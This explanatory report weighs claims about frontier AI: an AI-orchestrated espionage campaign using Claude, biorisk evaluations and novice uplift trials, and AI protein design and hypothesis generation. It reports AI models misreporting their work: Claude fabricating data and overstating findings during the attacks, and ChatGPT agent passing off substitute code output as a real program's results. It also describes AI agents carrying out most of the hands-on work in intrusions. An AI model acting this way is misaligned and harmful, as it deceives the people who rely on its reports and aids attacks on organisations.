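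Outsiders could not have verified the 80 to 90% figure from indicators alone, because a connection from a server looks much the same whether a person or a model ordered it. They would have needed a sample of the logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that nobody yet knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

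### Familiar tools and false findings

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the missing indicators and added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques. It wrote that the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods. The existing detections are good news for defenders, but they don't contradict the claim that Claude operated the tools.

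Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that claim too. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everybody else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But Anthropic's figure covers Claude's bad work as well as its good work, so it does not mean that Claude was right 90% of the time. Anthropic admits in its report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it told them.

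Others had obtained similar results by then. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human testers on a live network. Tentler's doubts became harder to sustain in 2026, when Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in the UK government's tests.

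Claude's false findings are a bigger problem for Anthropic's evidence, because the company's logs record what Claude reported, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the handful of successful intrusions, but it doesn't say how. It might have asked the victims or looked for stolen data in the logs. The logs would be weaker evidence if Claude had invented some of that data.

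### Was the success rate low?

Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people would have done better. If "a handful" means three to five, the group succeeded against 10 to 17% of its targets. It is unclear whether that rate is low, because there is no figure for a similar group attacking the same organisations by hand.

A low success rate may also have been acceptable to the attackers. Based on the longest times in Anthropic's two examples, 30 attempts would have taken 15 hours of the operators' time, or three to five hours per success, plus a share of the work on the framework. The time per success would be higher if they spent much longer checking Claude's false findings.

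### Why would Chinese spies use Claude?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch the group. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. But the group hid its location behind a private network and spread its work over many accounts, which seems inconsistent with wanting publicity. Graham said the hackers used an American model because American technology was the best available.

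Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein and Graham cited technical evidence from the hidden network, targets that matched China's known interests, and the group's working hours, including lunch breaks and time off for a Chinese holiday. The hours fit many people in that time zone and would be easy to fake. The network evidence is probably the best, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

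Some of the criticism was about motives, which can't establish whether the campaign happened as described. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta, which competed with Anthropic, had released such models. Anthropic also had interests at stake. Its report presents Claude as crucial for defence, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

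### Anthropic's reply and its unique view

Klein said that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that it had information-sharing agreements with. He told CyberScoop that "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", but the article doesn't quote him giving a reason. Protecting the victims would be a good reason to withhold their names, and a continuing investigation could justify keeping server addresses secret for a while. Neither reason explains why Anthropic left out the names of the tools or how it arrived at its percentage.

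Some specialists found the account plausible and valuable. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that only AI vendors can see well enough how attackers use their models. Forrester's analysts would have liked a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK and judged the attack not quite autonomous, but they took the account's main features seriously. If labs could publish only what outsiders can verify, the public would learn very little about such misuse.

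Sharing the indicators privately also provides a weak check. A company that received them could have objected publicly if they matched nothing, and none seems to have done so. But recipients might have kept their doubts to themselves, and they would not have seen Claude's logs.

### What came later

US officials repeated the claim without adding much evidence. On 26 November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) sent Anthropic a letter that asked it to testify and restated the company's findings. The headline of the committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), used more cautious wording than Anthropic had, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing, members of both parties treated the attack as an established fact. Graham testified under oath, which gives Anthropic's account more weight,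 but he was speaking for the company.

In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a Senate committee about an attack that used an AI tool, but her example was an extortion operation from August 2025, not this campaign (Defense One, 2026). Her choice neither confirms the campaign nor shows that she doubted it, since she may simply have preferred the other case. No organisation seems to have publicly identified itself as a victim of the campaign.

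Later cases offer more support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operations at least as automated as the 2025 campaign. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them students, left AI agents searching for software flaws unattended. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that spied on hotel guests through the hotels' WiFi, and notes that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July.

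Most of these accounts also rest on Anthropic's logs, and Microsoft's report supports the claim about the method of theft but not the claim about how much of the work AI did. But together with the tests by outsiders, these accounts are good evidence that AI agents can do most of the hands-on work in an intrusion, which many specialists doubted in November 2025. The claims about this particular campaign have gained much less support, and outsiders still can't check the number of targets, the link to the Chinese state or the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

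The September report provides indicators for several of its new cases, including the attackers' server addresses, and names the malware in the Russian case. Its section on hacking mentions the November group only in passing and gives no indicators for it. The group's label has also changed from GTG-1002 to GTG-10002, if they are the same group. After ten months, the risk of tipping off the attackers is a poor reason to leave out the indicators.

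The report also calls the November campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than "high confidence" but may just be loose wording. Anthropic moved closer to its critics on the importance of autonomy, writing that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

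## Claims that models could help novices with dangerous biology

OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their models might give a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon, and that they cannot rule this out. A specialist can't settle the question by checking one result, as they could with a proof or a software flaw, and it would be unethical to test whether beginners can make a weapon with a model's help. The evidence therefore comes from substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

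### What the companies said

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It did so because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach the company's "High" level of biological risk. A month later, OpenAI applied that label to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give a beginner meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach". It repeated the wording for GPT-5 in August.

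The labs used much the same language a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

In each case the company was announcing a decision about safeguards. It did not claim to have shown whether the model can help a novice build a weapon, so it would be wrong to report either that it can or that it can't. The companies' interests could lead them to err in either direction. Ho and Berg point out that a lab has a reason to underreport dangerous abilities, because finding them means more safety work. But a warning can also make a model sound powerful.

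The two companies' thresholds are similar. Anthropic's come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | "CB-1": significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining known weapons and deploying them |
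| Upper threshold | "Critical": helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without people | "CB-2": replacing scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Position in 2026 | Treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical | Treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 |

Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significant" in these definitions. A model that doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million might still not matter much. Anthropic also revised its upper threshold in May 2026, so its verdicts from before and after that date are based on slightly different thresholds.

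### The Virology Capabilities Test

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest possible evidence. Most published evidence is weaker. Ho and Berg looked at eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that automatically graded question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight companies had apparently published no biological evaluations at all.

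Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative of the common question tests. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote the questions, which are about experiments that had gone wrong and often include a picture. They tried to choose problems whose answers are hard to find online. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time with four statements, and less often with more.

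SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

The strict grading may make that gap look bigger than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and a person's errors were independent. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 91% correctly would get about 56%. The model would still be clearly better than the experts, but a difference of 13 percentage points per statement would have made its score two and a half times theirs.

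Scores in different reports may not be comparable either. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent describes 350 of SecureBio's virology questions and an average human score of 40%, while the card for Astra describes 322 and an average human score of 22.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no image.

### How OpenAI reached "High"

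OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four sets of test questions. The model refused some of the questions, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on the model's ability.

| Test | Expert score used as the threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
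| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds by OpenAI's method, but only two if refusals count as wrong. The difference comes from the tacit knowledge test, where the model answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Leaving out the refusals, it got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is also above the threshold, though the refused questions may have been harder. OpenAI's reading is reasonable for a company that wants to be cautious. OpenAI also thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may have become too easy to be useful, and is considering dropping both.

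A low score on such tests would be reassuring, as Ho and Berg note, but a high score is ambiguous because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer.

### SecureBio's tests before release

SecureBio also tests some of OpenAI's models before release and publishes the principles it follows as an independent evaluator. In one report, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any of the human experts had. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol later set records on three of four knowledge tests. A version of Sol without safety training also found a way past certain checks on DNA orders, but SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient to use in practice. Astra then set another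 record on the virology test, with 57.8%, but scored lower than Sol on a test of rare expert knowledge, with 61.6% against 67.6%.

The reports are most useful where specialists watched a model work. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a program for designing proteins. The agent failed to install it, wrote substitutes, and presented their output as the real program's results. A novice would probably have believed them. OpenAI invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement. Some of its errors could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI published these opinions in the same document in which it first treated the model as High capability.

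### Trials with novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested whether novices can get good answers from AI models. One group had several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and another had only the internet. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several tests. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, even on tasks done at a computer.

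In other trials, people wrote plans for a biological attack and specialists graded them. OpenAI published an early and much-discussed trial of this kind in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant.

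Critics including Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's correction for the number of comparisons it made was too strict, and that some of the gain in accuracy would have counted as significant without it. There is good reason to correct, because researchers who run ten independent tests where there is no real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten is held to a 0.5% threshold.

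The objection to the statistical correction was reasonable, because stricter standards also make researchers miss more real effects, and in a safety test a missed danger is probably worse than a false alarm. But dropping the correction would not have made the gain larger. The gain was less than one point on a ten-point scale, on a written task, and most of it went to people with PhDs.

In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that those people had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, although doing so would have given an attacker little help. Such gaps were common at the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark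 evaluations?* (2025) found that the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each included some useful details that the other two left out.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a later trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Because the participants were experts, the trial provides little evidence about novices.

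### 153 novices in a laboratory

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions instead of assessments with little theory or rigour. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues released the largest public study of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted real laboratory work. Earlier public laboratory studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

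The participants, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques or gave them instructions for the experiments, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

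The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
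| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The small difference in the main outcome favoured the group without AI and could easily be chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people with good attendance it was 0.025, which meets that threshold, but the researchers compared four tasks, and the correction that Marcus disliked would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

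Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing the completion rates.

They also found that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anybody who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Using their model, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

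### "No significant difference"

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers and outside forecasters were both too optimistic. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

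Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it did nothing. A trial like this would come out "not significant" about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it did nothing. A reader who learns only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts, four successes against five, lower it to about 30%. The trial is evidence against a large effect on the main outcome, but a doubling remains quite possible.

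It also puts a rough upper limit of about 2.6 times on the likely improvement in a typical task, for these models and these participants. Zhang and colleagues had found roughly a fourfold improvement on computer tasks with models from about the same period. The two ratios measure different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the help novices got on computer tasks did not carry over to the laboratory.

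### Wrong advice from 2025 models

The participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, and a later analysis gives a specific reason for this caution.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which includes some choices that a person can make on a computer before touching any equipment. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made it look as if nearly all the failures were due to poor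 hands-on technique.

But many of them had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a faulty plan and 17 had a sound one. Among people with a sound plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench even with a sound plan, and the people with sound plans may also have been more careful workers.

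Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, especially when a novice wrote a poor prompt, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those consequential mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice at one step does not show how many more people would finish. No comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI says in the Astra card that further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat the model as High.

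The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in a dish of cells. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Biologists have long argued about tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Sceptics of AI risk say a chatbot can't supply it. Ho and Berg take this objection seriously, because neither multiple-choice questions nor written plans test physical skill, but they think it is somewhat overstated. Expert virologists treat physical skill as one obstacle among several, and some tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could explain if asked.

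Jia, Bostock and Mak work at SecureBio, and they and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so society should not rely on novices being bad at laboratory work.

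The trial supports part of this. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Yet 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks. A determined person could spend much longer, and Ho and Berg mention short timescales as one reason a laboratory trial might underestimate the danger.

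If Jia and colleagues are right, AI also has less to add for the easier skills, because novices can already learn them from videos. Any large uplift would have to come from help with the planning and judgement that are hard to learn alone, where the 2025 models fell short and the 2026 models appear to have improved. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent similarly expected people with some laboratory experience to benefit most, but Hong and colleagues did not test anyone with that experience.

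AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes the strongest claim, that publicly available models with a virologist's knowledge increase the risk "by orders of magnitude". The trial found no effect that large for mid-2025 models. But it measured only the performance of people who had agreed to take part and were being paid. If AI also leads more people to believe they could carry out such a project, the total risk could grow faster than any one person's chance of success, and a trial like this could not detect that.

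Sceptics also see equipment as an obstacle. A suitable laboratory is expensive, and virologists say it is difficult to acquire one without attracting attention. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to one. The trial did not test this obstacle, because Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

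## Claims of biological discovery: protein designs and research hypotheses

It is easier to test whether a model has designed a working protein than whether it could help a novice make a weapon, because a laboratory can make the protein and see what it does. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. The announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports "evidence of binding across five targets". Google had claimed two other biological discoveries in 2025, one about how DNA spreads between bacteria and one about a cancer drug.

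### Binding and hit rates

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many useful proteins, called binders, work by sticking to one other molecule, the target. Most antibody cancer drugs are binders, according to Adaptyv, a Swiss company that makes and tests proteins for outside designers. To create a new binder, a designer usually plans a shape that fits part of the target's surface, finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and picks the most promising candidates to test in the laboratory. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind to the target.

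Scientists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant, K_D. At a target concentration c, the fraction of binder molecules bound to a target is c/(c + K_D), so a lower K_D means tighter binding. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), 72% of binder molecules are bound if K_D is 3.9 nM, and 18% if it is 45 nM.

The hit rate depends on how the laboratory tests for binding. A weak binder with a K_D of 10,000 nM is 50% occupied when the target's concentration is 10,000 nM, but only 9% occupied at 1,000 nM. A laboratory testing at the higher concentration might count it as a hit when one testing at the lower concentration might miss it.

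### What OpenAI tested

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five targets, working from the targets' three-dimensional structures. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%.

More than half of the hits were against one target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The last column below assumes that OpenAI divided the 322 designs equally among the targets, which it may not have done.

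| Target | Designs that bound | Hit rate with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% |

The claim of success on all five targets depends on a single design for TrkA. If the test wrongly reported binding for 1% of proteins, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false hit among 64 designs. Nothing suggests that this hit is false, but it needs a repeat measurement more than the other 34 do.

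In the second experiment, the models redesigned sequences for proteins that already had a suitable structure. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound their targets. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the task was much easier because the starting proteins were known to work. To judge how impressive the rates are, a reader would need to know how much the new sequences differ from the old ones and how often an existing tool succeeds at the same task.

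### How much of the design was GPT-6's?

OpenAI called its paper *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology: Beyond Specialized Models*. The title goes further than the laboratory evidence. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes but specialised models wrote the sequences. In the second, the GPT-6 models wrote sequences for existing shapes. oaoage notes that the work did not demonstrate design from start to finish. OpenAI disclosed the specialised models' role, so the problem is the title, not concealment.

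The choice of which designs to test can greatly change the hit rate. Suppose a model produces 10,000 designs and only 1% of them would bind. A filter that keeps half of the 100 good designs and 4% of the bad ones leaves 50 good designs and 396 bad ones. The laboratory's hit rate would then be about 11%, mostly because of the filter. OpenAI could have measured GPT-6.2's own contribution by running shapes from another program through the same sequence and selection tools and testing both sets side by side.

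OpenAI's best computational results also came from a different model. On MotifBench, which tests whether a program can build a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an internal OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a widely used specialised program. But GPT-6.2, which designed the binders for the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. Nobody has yet made the internal model's MotifBench designs in a laboratory, and oaoage reports that some of the tests OpenAI used may partly reward memory.

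### Is 11% a good hit rate?

凤凰网 compared the 10.9% with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper and put the difference in its headline. Allowing only for chance, 322 designs put the true rate between about 8% and 15%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison is still rough. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson and colleagues, 2023) used five targets, three of which (IL-7Rα, PD-L1 and TrkA) were also among OpenAI's, and only nine of OpenAI's 35 hits were against those three. Watson and colleagues also screened for binding at 10,000 nM, a concentration at which fairly weak binders can count as hits.

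RFdiffusion is also an old baseline. The University of Washington, where it was developed, announced in October 2026 that a newer open-source model surpassed its predecessors (UW Medicine, *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*, 2026). Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, used its model ESMFold2 to design binders for five targets, including PD-L1. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports hit rates of 36% to 88%, depending on the target, and sensibly advises readers to discount those rates according to how difficult their own target is.

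The most detailed comparison comes from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed binders by running open-source specialist programs. Two outside laboratories made the proteins without knowing which model had designed them. The table also includes the paper's figures for a large collection of earlier designs and for an open competition to bind the protein RBX1.

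| Who or what designed the binders | Targets | Tested | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models for sequences and selection | 5 | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Earlier designs in a public benchmark | 13 | 3,532 | 391 | 11.1% |
| Claude, running specialised programs | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |
| Entrants in the RBX1 competition | 1 | 245 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Claude on RBX1 | 1 | 90 | 28 | 31.1% |

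OpenAI's result is ordinary by this standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic calls 10 to 15% typical for the field. Anthropic has a reason to put the typical figure low, having just reached 27% itself, but the benchmark's 11.1% supports its estimate.

An ordinary hit rate would still be notable for a general-purpose model that has to work out a protein's shape by reasoning and writing code. A few years earlier, designers had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 candidates to find a binder. But this evidence gives a scientist who just wants a binder little reason to prefer GPT-6.2's shapes to a specialised program's.

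### Why the rates vary so much

The hit rate often depends more on the target protein than on the designer. Claude had an 80% hit rate on the protein TREM2 but found no binder for another, MBP. Results for Google DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProteo were similarly uneven in 2024, when 88% of its designs bound one viral protein and none bound TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. A lab that chose its targets after seeing such results could report almost any hit rate. Anthropic took its targets from Adaptyv's earlier competitions and benchmarks, which makes such selection harder and provides human results for comparison.

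Claude's 26.8% binding rate also depended on how many of its designs the laboratories tested. Claude ranked 30 designs for each target in each campaign, and 49% of its first choices bound. If Anthropic had tested only those, it could truthfully have announced a rate nearly twice as high. Anthropic also left out 120 designs for a sixteenth target because that protein clumped together during testing. Shanehsazzadeh openly gives this reason, and it is fair, but counting those designs as failures would lower the rate to 24.6%.

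The measured binding strength of a single protein can vary between tests. Claude's best binder for RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nM. According to Adaptyv, the competition's winning entry measured 25.7 nM in the original contest, but 45 nM when the company made it again and tested it on the same plate as Claude's. Claude's binder was therefore about seven or about twelve times tighter, depending on which measurement is used. The second comparison is better because both proteins went through the same test on the same day.

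### What specialists made of AI protein design

An outside commentator, Horsman (2026), raised the same doubt about how much of the work on the designs was Claude's. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman praised Anthropic for releasing its prompt, designs and data, but pointed out that Claude had coordinated specialist programs that protein designers already use every day, not suddenly learned protein physics. It also had very detailed instructions from Anthropic, in a prompt of about 16,000 words, roughly a third of which was scientific guidance. Horsman put the computing time for the run on all the targets at 12,500 hours on high-end chips, and guessed that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

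Adaptyv was more enthusiastic and judged that Claude had matched or surpassed expert designers at running these programs. The company sells the tests that such designs need, so it benefits if more people design proteins with AI. Adaptyv also reported that Claude did not beat the best entry in its competition on the Nipah virus.

These assessments apply only partly to GPT-6.2, because the two companies made different claims. Anthropic claimed that Claude could do an expert's job with an expert's tools, and it tested the whole job. OpenAI tested parts of the job and claimed that its models could do without some of the tools. There is little doubt that some of both companies' proteins bind, but it is uncertain how much GPT-6.2 contributed to OpenAI's results and how its shapes would compare with those from current tools under equal conditions.

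Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug, so "designed a working protein" does not mean "discovered a medicine". Researchers still have to test whether the protein binds to other molecules, stays stable, has the intended effect in living cells and is safe.

### Google's AI co-scientist

On 19 February 2025 Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. The best-known example came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent years studying pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the team kept finding nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species.

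The team had worked out the answer but not yet published it. A cf-PICI builds its own head and joins it to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. When Penadés asked Google's system the question, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

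The BBC headline "AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years" compared two different tasks. The system produced a hypothesis in two days, while much of the scientists' time had gone into the experiments that showed it was true. Penadés did tell the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work, which is a reasonable estimate of its value but hard to test. The BBC also described the superbugs as making tails, when in fact the cf-PICIs acquire them.

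Penadés and colleagues gave a more careful account in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025). They had given the system several unsolved questions, but checking its answers would have taken long experiments. They chose the gene transfer question as a quicker test because they already knew the answer. This is a good test of whether the system can reach a correct idea, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it does so.

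### What the 2023 paper contained

The scientists gave the system more help than most news readers would have guessed. According to Google's paper, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025), they supplied a one-page document with background on cf-PICIs and references to relevant research. One of these references, a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, gives about half of the answer in its title, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*.

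The missing half was that the tails could come from phages of different species. Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist in March 2025 that the team had thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside. Le Page suggested that the system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the limitation that had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told him.

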